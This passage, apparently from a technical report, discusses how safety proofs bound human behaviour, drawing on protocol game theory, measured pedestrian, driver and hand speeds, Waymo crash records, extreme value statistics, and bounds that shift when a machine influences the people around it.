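CheckMate also examined payments that pass through intermediaries. Suppose Dina sends Erik $100 through three intermediaries, each of whom should earn $1. Dina locks $103 for the first, who locks $102 for the second, who locks $101 for the third, who locks $100 for Erik. Erik collects his money by revealing a secret. Each intermediary then uses the secret to collect from the person before them.

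The third intermediary can instead give the secret directly to the first. The first collects $103 and the third has paid $100, so together they make $3 instead of $2. The second earns nothing for locking up money. This attack, already known as the Wormhole attack, was one of 16 counterexamples to collusion resilience that CheckMate found. No condition on the amounts prevents it, so the designers would have to change the protocol.

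In *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security*, Rain, Brugger and colleagues (2024) rewrote CheckMate and cut the time to analyze a three-player routing game with 21,688 nodes from 243 seconds to 7. A four-player version has 144,342,306 nodes and would not fit in 200 gigabytes of storage. In *Divide and Conquer*, Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues (2025) therefore generated it in pieces, analyzed 1,440 subgames separately and kept only the results. The routing protocol failed all three tests and passed only a weaker form of immunity that ignores infinitesimal losses.

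CheckMate's definition of security allows a different defense for each test. In an example from Bocevska and colleagues, a company considers entering a rival's market, and honest behavior is to stay out. In the proof of weak immunity, the rival tolerates a newcomer, while in the proof of collusion resilience it starts a price war that hurts both companies. This game fails the practicality test, but another protocol could pass all three tests even if no single plan satisfies them all. A real participant would then have to know which kind of attack they faced.

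### Some people arbitrary, the rest self-interested

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may do anything, whether from a fault or from malice. Traditional protocols tolerate a limited number of Byzantine participants and assume that the rest follow instructions. That limit is hard to justify when every participant could gain by cheating.

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) divides participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even against their own interest, while rational ones deviate only if they gain by it. The protocols tolerate up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine participants out of n and assume that all the others are rational, so they do not rely on altruists. The prototype, a service in which people store backups on each other's computers, could save 100 megabytes to 10 machines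 in under four minutes and recover the data even if three failed.

Someone with goals the designer did not foresee counts as Byzantine, so one person's surprising behavior does not invalidate the proof. But colluders count as Byzantine too. In the group of 30 co-workers that Aiyer and colleagues had in mind, at most nine can be Byzantine, so ten who colluded to cheat would exceed the limit.

*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) connects this idea to mechanism design. In a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium, each of the n people does best by following the plan whatever any k others do, as long as the rest follow it. With k = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and with k = n − 1 everyone has a dominant strategy. Eliaz also requires the outcome to remain acceptable when up to k people deviate. For rules that meet certain conditions, a planner can achieve this if there are at least three people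 and k is less than n/2 − 1, so a group of ten can include three who behave unpredictably.

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, count colluders and unpredictable people separately. A strategy is (k, t)-robust if no member of a coalition of up to k people can gain by deviating, whatever t others do. They ask when participants can replace a trusted mediator with messages among themselves and keep this property. The answer depends on what else the designer can assume:

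| Condition | Largest coalition among 10 people, one of them unpredictable | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 3(t + k) < n | 2 | None on the size of payoffs |
| 3t + 2k < n | 3 | Known payoffs and a credible punishment |
| 2(t + k) < n | 3 | Known payoffs and cryptography |
| 2t + k < n | 7 | Known payoffs, cryptography and a credible punishment |

With cryptography, the guarantee allows a small gain from deviating.

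All these limits need evidence. In Li's experiment, 29 percent of the ranked lists contained an error. If ten people erred independently at that rate, more than three would err about a third of the time, exceeding Eliaz's limit. The proportion of errors is more predictable in larger groups, but only if people do not all make the same mistake at once, for instance by following the same bad advice.

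### Plans short enough to follow

A protocol may be safe only for people who carry out a complicated plan. *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (2020), by Wojciech Jamroga and colleagues, measures a plan's complexity by writing it as a list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and counting the symbols in the conditions. An invented example is a voter's plan for checking a vote, "if I have a receipt and the results are public, compare them; otherwise, wait". The first condition has three symbols (receipt, and, public) and the second (otherwise) has one, so the complexity is 4.

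A verifier can then determine whether a voter has a plan of at most a given complexity that guarantees a goal, such as checking that the system counted their vote correctly. This excludes protections that are too complex for most voters to use. It does not show that voters will follow a simple plan, since they may not know it or care enough to do so.

Assuming a limit on the complexity of an attacker's plan is riskier, because a proof that no ten-symbol plan can break an election does not cover an attacker who uses a computer to follow a thousand-symbol plan.

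### What the proofs take on trust

An incentive proof depends on the payoffs the designer wrote down. Eliaz mentions Israeli Arab voters who preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but stayed home to punish Barak. A model in which voters care only about who wins would wrongly predict that they vote for Barak. A proof of practicality also assumes that people will choose an option even if it is better by only one cent, so it doesn't cover someone whose choices are merely close to optimal.

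Treating inconvenience as infinitesimal can also hide real costs. Locking up $10,000 for two weeks costs about $19 at 5 percent annual interest, but this counts as no loss under the weaker form of immunity. Other payoffs change while the protocol runs. Bocevska (2025) notes that existing frameworks cannot model outside factors such as exchange rates. Transaction fees pose a similar problem, because a balance that covers the fee when the channel opens may not cover it later.

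CheckMate partly accounts for side payments. It adds up a group's payoffs, so members cannot make a deviation profitable by sharing the proceeds. But the total excludes bribes from anyone outside the game, which could make a deviation worthwhile.

The list of moves may also be incomplete. In April 2022, an attack cost the cryptocurrency protocol Beanstalk about $180 million. Participants who had deposited more money had more votes on changes to the protocol, and large depositors normally have a reason to protect the project. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a single transaction, used it to gain a large majority of the votes, approved a proposal that handed over the protocol's funds, and repaid the loan. A proof that assumed voters could deposit only their own money would not have covered this move.

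The loan came from other protocols, so a model of Beanstalk alone could easily have left it out. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) argues that analyzing protocols in isolation often misses such interactions, and proposes modeling applications, the network and the underlying blockchain as connected games. The proof would then cover more of the possible moves, but people would still have to identify those moves and include them in the model.

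## Testing whether people stay inside the bound

People cross roads and reach toward machines many times a day, so engineers can record these movements and count how often they fall outside the admissible behavior set. Counting past behavior would probably not have revealed the loan attack on Beanstalk, however.

### How many encounters a claim needs

Suppose people exceed a bound in a fraction p of encounters, independently each time. The chance of seeing no exceedance in N encounters is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN), which falls to 5 percent when pN is about 3. An engineer who sees none in N encounters can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million encounters without an exceedance. With one exceedance, the limit rises to about 4.7/N, and the same claim requires about 4.7 million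 encounters.

Encounters are often not independent. Suppose 60 people each reach toward a machine four times and nobody exceeds the assumed speed. If the 240 reaches are independent, the limit is 1.25 percent. If each person always reaches at about the same speed, the sample has only 60 independent observations, and the limit is 5 percent.

Video recordings have the same problem. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* measures how often a pedestrian's true position falls inside the predicted set, which is the right quantity for testing soundness. But it reserved only about 100 seconds of recordings from an intersection in Tianjin, China, for the test. Those recordings contain many positions, but probably from only a few groups of people crossing together.

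### Three hours on a campus in Aachen

Developers can take the values that IEEE 2846 leaves open from published measurements, such as those in IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022). *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) instead takes values from drone video of a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The recordings cover almost three hours on weekdays and include 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

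Their program treated each car in turn as the automated one, found the encounters that matched four situations from the standard, and used the most extreme value in each as the bound. These are some of the results:

| Situation | Encounters | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 1,464 | Speed at most 8.24 m/s |
| Cyclist crosses away from a crosswalk | 173 | Speed at most 13.13 m/s |
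| Vehicle ahead slows down | 328 | Braking at most 2.01 m/s² |
| Pedestrian ahead in the road slows down | 3 | Braking at most 0.95 m/s² |
| Vehicle behind slows down | 352 | Braking at least 0.0001 m/s² |

Nobody in the recordings exceeds these bounds, because the bounds are the extremes of the same recordings. The chance that someone new will exceed them can still be estimated with the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. If encounters are exchangeable, the next one exceeds the largest of N earlier values with probability at most 1/(N + 1). That is one in 1,465 for the speed of a crossing pedestrian, but one in four for the braking of a pedestrian ahead. The standard sets nine limits for a crossing pedestrian, so the chance of exceeding at least one of them could be up to nine times as high. These figures are optimistic because the same person can appear in several encounters.

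The crossing speed of 8.24 metres per second is a fast run. IEEE had found a maximum of 4.6 metres per second for jaywalkers at an intersection, and a developer who used that figure as a bound would have seen someone exceed it in Aachen within three hours.

The braking bound errs in the other direction. Cars can brake four or five times harder than 2.01 metres per second squared, but apparently nobody on the campus had to. In the earlier RSS example, the rear car needed a gap of 40.4 metres. If it could count on the front car never braking harder than 2.01, it would need only about 1.5 metres. (The RSS formula gives zero here, because it compares only where the two cars stop, and these cars come closest while still moving.)

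The last row of the table is close to vacuous, because it lets the car assume almost no braking by the driver behind. Assuming so little is probably realistic. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) warns that one can't assume every driver will brake fully in an emergency, or brake at all.

Regulators can also set a bound that most people exceed. *Letter on Using Realistic Pedestrian and Cyclist Velocities*, an undated letter to the European Commission from the European Transport Safety Council and two other groups, objects to a draft rule for automated cars. The draft required a car to avoid collisions only with pedestrians moving at up to 5 kilometres per hour and cyclists at up to 15. In Dutch cities, the average speed was 17.3 for ordinary bicycles and 20.1 for pedelecs, which are electrically assisted bicycles. Joggers also exceed the pedestrian limit. The letter proposes using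 roughly the 95th percentile of speeds instead, which would still leave about one person in twenty outside the bound.

### Estimating behavior rarer than the data

Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate hundred-year floods, extrapolates from fairly rare events to very rare ones. Analysts fit a curve either to the largest value in each block of time or to all values above a high threshold. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), which estimates crash risk from near misses, notes that the threshold method can make better use of limited data but depends heavily on the choice of threshold. The threshold method also typically requires analysts to deal with clusters of related values.

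De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, applied the threshold method to braking by the vehicle ahead. Twenty experienced drivers took one instrumented car around a 50-kilometre route six times each. In 63 hours, the vehicle ahead braked 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. The researchers kept the hardest tenth of these events, all with an average deceleration above u = 1.18 metres per second squared. They then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a value exceeds the threshold by more than z is

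(1 + γz/β)^(−1/γ).

The scale β sets how far values typically exceed the threshold, and the shape γ sets how slowly the tail thins out. If r events an hour pass the threshold, the deceleration that vehicles exceed only ε times an hour is

x = u + (β/γ) [(r/ε)^γ − 1].

Here r is 2.06, and the fit gave β = 0.36 and γ = 0.051. The resulting bounds are 2.34 metres per second squared for one exceedance in 10 hours and 3.36 for one in 100 hours. A second method, which smooths the recorded values without assuming a shape for the tail, gave 3.01 and 5.41 for the same two rates. Its bound for one exceedance in 100 hours is about 60 percent higher than the first method's, although both methods used the same recordings.

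The disagreement gets worse for rarer events. With about 130 events above the threshold, the standard error of γ is roughly 0.09, so values of −0.1 and 0.2 are both compatible with the data. Keeping β fixed, the formula gives:

| Shape γ | Exceeded once in 100 hours | Exceeded once in a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.7 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| 0.051 (fitted) | 3.4 m/s² | 8.9 m/s² |
| 0.2 | 4.6 m/s² | 32 m/s² |

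The last figure is about three times the deceleration ordinary tires can deliver. A negative γ implies a maximum, here about 4.8 metres per second squared, which an emergency stop can easily exceed. For events this rare, a physical limit on braking is more reliable than the fitted curve.

The method also assumes that the rarest events come from the same distribution as the moderately rare ones. Most of the data comes from drivers slowing for traffic lights, and a curve fitted to that kind of braking may be a poor guide to how a driver brakes when a child runs out. De Gelder and Op den Camp advise collecting roughly 1/ε hours of data, so a bound for one exceedance in a million hours would need about a million hours of recordings. Extrapolation therefore saves much less data than it first appears to.

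### Hands near machines

Factory bounds are older, and some rest on very small samples. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assumes a hand speed of 1.6 metres per second when it calculates how far the start buttons of a stamping press must be from the die. The distance is meant to protect against an after-reach, in which an operator starts the press, notices a crooked part and grabs for it. Garnett, Davis and colleagues, in *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*, trace the figure to a 1935 experiment in which the fastest of five men operating levers reached 1.58 metres per second. Garnett (2017), in *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant*, adds that American standards bodies later adopted the value for safeguarding robots.

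In the 1980s, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health tested 60 machine operators on a simulated press. *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators* (Jensen and Stobbe, 2016) reports that 40 percent of them could move their hands faster than 1.6 metres per second. Young men were the fastest group, and 10 of the 12 aged 20 to 30 exceeded that speed from the upper buttons.

That 40 percent counts only each operator's fastest reach. Jensen, in *Two-Hand Actuator Placement for Power Press Operation*, reanalyzed all 240 reaches from each button position:

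| Percentile of reaches | Upper buttons | Lower buttons |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.91 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| 90th | 1.68 m/s | 1.52 m/s |
| 95th | 2.14 m/s | 1.88 m/s |
| Fastest | 3.16 m/s | 3.63 m/s |

More than a tenth of reaches from the upper buttons exceeded OSHA's value, and more than a twentieth exceeded the 2 metres per second that ISO uses for a reaching arm. When Garnett and colleagues tested 60 students aged 19 to 30, the 95th-percentile hand speed was 2.83 metres per second from the upper buttons and 1.51 from the lower ones. In a thesis, Garnett estimates that protecting 95 percent of people aged 20 to 30 whose hands don't start on buttons would require a constant of 3.5 to 3.9 metres per second.

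These speeds come from experiments that asked people to reach fast. As Jensen points out, nobody knows how often operators make an after-reach in 100,000 cycles of a real press, so the data do not show how often per cycle an operator would exceed the bound.

The original investigators concluded that protecting everyone would take a constant of 3 metres per second, although the fastest reaches in the table were faster than that. Jensen argues that even this constant would put the buttons so far back that operators would have to lean forward on every cycle, and some could not reach the die.

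Extra distance also helps less than the safety formula implies, because a hand reaching farther has more room to accelerate. Jensen and Stobbe tested nine male engineering students and found that average hand speed from the upper buttons was about 0.255 + 2.785D metres per second, where D is the distance in metres. Moving the buttons from 0.4 to 0.6 metres away raises the speed from 1.37 to 1.93 metres per second, so the longer reach takes only about 0.02 seconds more.

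None of these press studies tested children, people running past a machine or people stumbling into it. *PRO-MIND* (2024) compares its robot controller with an earlier method that does address involuntary movements. The earlier method slows the robot near people to keep the probability of a sudden involuntary movement at no more than 15 percent. This may make a workplace calmer, but a safety proof would still have to allow for the movement.

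### After someone leaves the bound

Once a runtime monitor has detected a person exceeding the bound and switched to a fallback, the guarantees the machine can still make depend on how much room it had left.

In the corridor game, a robot moving at speed 3 needs a gap of at least 6 cells if it assumes the person moves at most one cell per step. If the person lunges two cells, a robot that started with this minimum gap may only be able to brake and reduce the impact. With a gap of 7, it can still stop in time after a single lunge. With a gap of 8, it can stop even if the person lunges at every step, so the guarantee still holds under the wider bound of two cells per step.

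A designer who wants the guarantee to hold even after someone exceeds the bound has to reserve the extra distance in advance, which gives up part of what the narrower bound gained. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an architecture for managing this trade-off, called *black-box simplex*. An advanced controller runs the machine as long as a simpler baseline controller could still recover from wherever the next couple of steps lead, so the verifier has to check recoverability only over a short horizon. But the baseline controller needs its own bound on human behavior, and that bound has to include the behavior that exceeded the first one and triggered the switch.

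Monitors that log every exceedance also let a company learn about its bound far sooner than waiting for crashes would. Near misses with human drivers could go into the same log. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades encounters by how hard the automated car has to brake. When another car cuts in, the paper classes required braking above 4.41 metres per second squared as high-risk and above 7.06, roughly the limit on a dry road, as infeasible. Companies could count how often each grade occurs when their cars drive in ordinary traffic.

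### What crashes reveal about other road users

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the largest published record. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That is 47 fewer crashes, according to Waymo's data page, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 50.

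This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on those roads. It is only indirect evidence about whether people stay inside any bound, because a car can avoid a crash after somebody exceeds the bound, and can crash when nobody has. The crash reports don't give the limits that Waymo's software assumes, but they do show people doing things that a bound based on traffic rules would exclude.

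One such rule is that oncoming drivers stay on their own side of the road. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo car, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* adds, from Waymo's report to the US road safety regulator, that the car crossed double yellow lines and that two Waymo riders reported injuries. According to Waymo's report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a speeding SUV in the same city crossed three lanes against the direction of traffic in September and collided head-on with a Waymo car that had begun to slow down.

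Other crashes broke limits that seem purely physical. In Dallas in August, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). In Miami Beach in July, a car making a U-turn knocked down a cyclist and pushed the bicycle into a stationary Waymo car, as The Machine Record documents. A limit on how fast people can run or cycle does not apply to someone a car has hit. Models that bound each road user separately, as RSS does, leave out the effect one road user can have on another's motion.

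Stopping, the usual fallback, doesn't guarantee safety either. In Atlanta in September, a driver ran into the back of a Waymo car waiting at a red light, and a passenger reported a moderate injury (The Machine Record). The next month, also in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a pickup truck going the wrong way, and the truck's trailer hit it as the truck turned (The Machine Record).

Crash statistics also omit encounters that end without contact. In August 2026, a two-year-old fell in a San Francisco crosswalk, and her father said a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her. Waymo maintains that the car would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell*). A bound that allows any speed from zero up to a maximum covers a child who falls and stays in the road.

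### Moving a bound to another place or time

Waymo's record also shows how little evidence may exist for a new city. Through March 2026, its cars had driven 80.6 million miles in Phoenix but only 5.4 million in Atlanta. If one kind of exceedance had never occurred in either city, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate would be about one per 27 million miles in Phoenix and one per 1.8 million in Atlanta. Applying the Phoenix figure to Atlanta assumes that people in the two cities behave alike, which no number of miles in Phoenix can establish. The record is also limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026).

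The road affects what people do. The Aachen recordings contain only three encounters with a pedestrian walking ahead of a car because the campus has wide sidewalks. On a village street without sidewalks, the same situation could be common. De Gelder and Op den Camp recorded one route in daylight and good weather, and warn that a system meant for other conditions needs additional arguments or data.

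Bounds also go out of date. Pedelecs raised cycling speeds, and the press constant stayed in use after the levers that the five men pulled in 1935 had been replaced. Data from before deployment are also weak because they record how people behave around human drivers, not automated ones.

An engineer can test whether a bound transfers to a new city by setting it with data from other cities and counting exceedances in the new one. The 3/N rule then applies only to the new city's encounters, so supporting a claim of one in a million there again takes about three million encounters without an exceedance. If the engineer changes the bound because of the test results, the count has to start over.

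## When the system can influence the people it is bounded against

Records of past behavior can also mislead because the machine changes how people act. Pedestrians may step out more often once they learn that driverless cars always stop, and a chatbot may talk users into something they would not have done alone. A proof based on those records would not cover the new behavior.

### Which limits survive

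Persuasion makes nobody run faster, so a limit on running speed holds whatever the machine says or does. A limit on what people tend to do is less secure. The four grounds for a bound differ in how well they withstand influence:

| Ground for the bound | What influence can change | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capacity | How often people move at full speed, and what equipment they use | The maximum for a given body and equipment |
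| Rules and norms | Whether people comply | Little, unless something enforces the rule |
| Incentives | What people want, and whether they understand the rules | A dominant strategy stays dominant whatever people come to believe about each other |
| Limited errors of reasoning | How large the errors get, for instance after false information | The limit, if someone measured it under the same influence |

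Equipment matters because a machine that cannot make a pedestrian faster on foot might still persuade them to ride a Segway, which raises their top speed from 2 to 8 metres per second in Hu's example.

A set of possible human behaviors assigns no probabilities, so it stays sound if the system only makes some of those behaviors more common. The system's influence can make the set unsound only by causing behavior that the designer left out.

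### The consistency condition

A policy-dependent bound is an admissible behavior set that changes with what the machine does. Write H(π) for the set that the proof uses when the machine follows policy π, and R(π) for everything people will in fact do in response to π. The proof has to establish that

L(π, h) ≤ p for every h in H(π),

and the guarantee applies to real people only if R(π) is contained in H(π). This second requirement is the consistency condition. The set used in the proof must contain the responses to the very policy being proven.

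An engineer can easily violate the condition by accident. Suppose she records people around a cautious machine, derives a narrow set of behaviors from the recordings, and uses that set to prove that a bolder machine is safe. The set is sound for the cautious policy, but people may behave differently around the bolder machine.

Suppose a car keeps a clearance of r metres around the path it predicts for each pedestrian. Pedestrians stray from that path by up to 1.2 − 0.4r metres (an invented rule), because they dodge more when the car comes closer. In recordings made with a clearance of 2 metres, nobody strays by more than 0.4 metres. The engineer therefore reduces the clearance to 0.4 metres, but people then stray by up to 1.04 metres. The consistency condition is r ≥ 1.2 − 0.4r, so the clearance must be at least about 0.86 metres. The engineer cannot work out this figure from the recordings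 without also knowing how strongly people react.

Influence can also make a bound narrower but still sound. A car that brakes early and visibly may make pedestrians' movements more regular, and a proof may use this if there is evidence about how people respond to early braking.

### Searching for a policy that breaks the bound

Developers usually choose a policy by comparing many candidates, and the comparison itself makes trouble more likely. Suppose each way of acting has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of making people break the bound. One chosen at random is almost certainly fine. But a search over 10,000 of them will come across at least one that breaks the bound with probability

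1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 percent.

A search over 50,000 candidates has a more than 99 percent chance of finding a policy that breaks the bound. Finding one does no harm unless the search selects it, which depends on whether breaking the bound raises the policy's score. It may well do so for a delivery robot whose score depends on speed, if one of its candidate movements startles people into jumping out of the way.

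The problem remains even if each candidate policy is tested. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that picking the most aggressive policy that still looks safe favors policies whose risk the data understate. For example, a policy under which people break the bound in 0.3 percent of encounters has a 5 percent chance of showing no violations in 1,000 encounters. Among 100 such policies, at least one will almost certainly show none.

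Statisticians can correct for this. To limit the exceedance rate of all 10,000 candidates at once with 95 percent confidence, an engineer who sees no exceedances must raise the limit from 3/N to about 12.2/N. To get the same limit as before, the engineer needs about four times as many encounters per candidate. The correction also requires encounters with every candidate, including the dangerous ones.

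Prinster and colleagues avoid testing dangerous policies by reusing data from a policy already known to be safe. If a car honks in 1 percent of encounters under the safe policy and would honk in 20 percent under a new one, each recorded honk counts 20 times in the estimate of the new policy's risk. Their method caps this ratio, which keeps the new policy close to the old one, and loosens the cap only as long as the estimated risk stays within the user's limit. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem for machines that update their policy repeatedly, and aims for a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of on average.

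Prinster and colleagues state that the reweighting is valid if the environment is stationary. For a machine among people, this means a person reacts to a honk the same way whichever policy produced it. People who hear honking all day may stop reacting, and the old data don't show that.

### A robot arm that plans around its own influence

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents SLIDE, a method that builds a policy-dependent bound into a safety calculation. In its example, a robot arm and a human arm reach for objects on a table with two mugs and two bottles, and neither side knows which object the other wants. The simulated human prefers a different type of object from the robot's, so a robot that moves confidently toward a bottle can make the human switch to a mug and get out of its way.

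A neural network forecasts the human's movements over the next second, given the robot's planned movements over the next two seconds. The forecast gives several possible patterns of movement, each with a probability. SLIDE drops the improbable patterns, drops the improbable actions within the others, and takes the range of what remains as the admissible behavior set. It then solves the worst-case game within that set. As in *Deception Game*, the state includes the robot's belief, but here the robot must reach an object as well as avoid a collision. The state has 39 variables, so Pandya and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the solution.

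They ran 1,000 simulated trials with each controller and allowed 15 seconds per trial:

| Controller | Collisions | Reached an object | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety component | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Simple hand-tuned safety rule | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Worst-case human | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Forecast that ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

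SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the worst-case controller. The difference in collisions, 19 against 14, could easily be due to chance. As in the *Deception Game* trials, the worst-case controller's failures probably come from the neural approximation or unsafe starting positions.

The speed came from smaller sets. On a scale where the physical limit is 20, SLIDE's set had an average width of about 8, compared with 12.5 for the forecast that ignored the robot's plan. Around the moments when the human changed goals, the widths were about 12.8 and 13.7, respectively. Conditioning on the plan therefore narrowed the set much less when the robot was visibly influencing the human than when the human was not changing course.

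Pandya and colleagues also tested two kinds of human that the forecaster had never seen. With a stubborn human who never changed goals, SLIDE collided in 1.8 percent of trials, about as often as before. The forecast usually still included the stubborn person's real movements among its patterns. In one example, the robot first tried to make the human switch goals, then took another object instead. With an adversarial human, who always reached for the object the robot seemed to be going for, collisions rose to 3.8 percent. They suggest switching to the worst-case controller when the forecasts turn out to be poor.

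SLIDE does not fully meet the consistency condition. During training, the plan given to the forecaster came from a simple controller that heads for the nearest object, while the robot's movements came from the policy it was learning. The set therefore contains forecast responses to a plan that the robot may not carry out. The forecaster was also trained on the same simulated human used in the main test, so the results do not show whether real people would give way as reliably.

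### People who get used to the robot

A correct forecast of how someone responds to a robot today may be wrong after twenty interactions. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, argue that most earlier methods assume a fixed response to each robot action. For example, if a driver slows down when an autonomous car cuts in, these methods assume the driver will do the same next time. In their earlier experiments, people learned within 12 interactions to ignore the robot's attempts to influence them.

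In one study, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a small drone kept crossing their path. The drone tried to make them wait and had to back up if they did not. Each person encountered two versions of the drone, 25 times each. The standard version planned its movements as if people would respond to them in a fixed way. The other version sometimes gave way early and sometimes late, so that people could not predict what it would do. The standard version spent significantly more time backing up. It also seemed to lose influence as the session went on, but that trend was not statistically significant.

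In the other study, 20 people drove a simulated car next to an automated one. They drove 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection with each of three controllers for the automated car. All three controllers initially made people slow down or give way. With the standard controller, and with a version that added random noise, people found ways around the automated car's maneuvers. Only the controller that modeled how people would adapt still influenced them at the end.

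The researchers measured influence, not whether people stayed inside a bound, and most participants were young men at one university. The results still matter for the consistency condition because the set R(π) has to include what people do once they know the policy well, which a test cannot show if each person meets the machine only once. A controller that keeps its influence by staying unpredictable may also make people's behavior harder to bound, since they have to guess what it will do.

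### Predictions that change what they predict

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general theory of this feedback, called performative prediction, in 2020. For example, a bank uses a credit model to decide who gets a loan, and the loan affects whether the borrower later defaults. A prediction rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data that results from using it. Developers who keep retraining on new data hope to end up at such a rule.

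In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask when conformal prediction can work at that point. They measure the strength of the feedback by a number L. If two prediction rules are a distance d apart, the probability of any event can differ by at most L × d between the data they generate. In a simple version of the bank example, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any credit score. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a loan changes the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points, L is 0.2.

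Feedback magnifies small uncertainties. Suppose a car drives more gently when it predicts that more pedestrians will step out, and the gentler driving encourages them to do so. If it predicts a share θ, the share who actually step out is 0.05 + 0.9θ. The prediction is stable when it equals the resulting share, which happens at 0.05/(1 − 0.9), or 50 percent. If the constant were 0.06, the stable prediction would be 60 percent. For any given prediction, the data from the two cases differ by only one percentage point, even though the stable shares differ by ten.

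In general, feedback of L multiplies an error by 1/(1 − L) and multiplies the data needed for a given accuracy by the square of that factor. Feedback of 0.5 requires about 4 times as much data as no feedback, and 0.9 requires about 100 times as much.

The method fails at L = 1. Suppose the share who step out is always slightly above whatever the car predicts, or else always slightly below. For any amount of data, the difference between the two cases can be too small to detect, but retraining leads to nearly everyone stepping out in the first case and nearly no one in the second. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no procedure can guarantee the promised accuracy in every such environment unless it sometimes returns the set of all possible outcomes.

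A set containing every possible outcome is useless as a forecast, but it may still help in a safety proof, because a machine can sometimes act safely whatever people do. The theorem therefore limits how far data can narrow a bound under strong feedback, but does not affect worst-case proofs. It also covers all environments with a given L, so a particular environment with strong feedback may be easier to predict.

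### Recalibrating after each change of policy

When a system changes its policy in response to recordings of people, the next encounter is no longer generated in the same way as the recorded ones, so the ranking argument behind conformal prediction fails.

An obvious fix is to deploy the new policy, record people again, recalibrate and repeat until nothing changes. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) prove that this process converges if the feedback is weak enough that each round shrinks any difference between two starting points. In simulations with two or three moving agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6 percent over other conformal methods.

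The guarantee applies only once the process has settled. In the clearance example, recalibration takes the car from 2 metres to 0.4, then 1.04, 0.78 and 0.89, and every second value is too small to be safe. If people reacted more strongly and strayed by up to 3 − 1.5r metres, the swings would grow. Starting from 1.5 metres, the clearance would go to 0.75, then about 1.9, then about 0.2. Any clearance of at least 1.2 metres would still be safe, but recalibration would never settle on one.

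Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin for the change in policy. If q is the radius that fits people's behavior under the current policy, the radius for the next policy must be at least

q + β × (the size of the policy change),

where β limits how far people's paths can shift for each unit of change in the machine's plan. A larger change needs a larger radius, which keeps the machine from changing too much at once. In the clearance example, each metre of change in clearance shifts people by at most 0.4 metres. Starting from 2 metres, the rule gives (0.4 + 0.4 × 2)/1.4, or 0.86 metres, which is the smallest safe value.

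They tested this on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with 1,000 walks per round and a target of 90 percent coverage. When the car recalibrated without the extra margin, the share of walks that stayed inside the predicted region fell to nearly zero in the early rounds before recovering. The share also collapsed when the car kept its first calibration. When it recalibrated with the margin, coverage stayed at the target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. In a second test with six simulated quadcopters, every method avoided collisions, because the other five had also learned to avoid them and hardly needed to react to the change in policy.

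*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same kind of margin to controllers that adjust their actions as they run. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) addresses the related task of limiting an average loss while the deployed decision threshold shifts the data.

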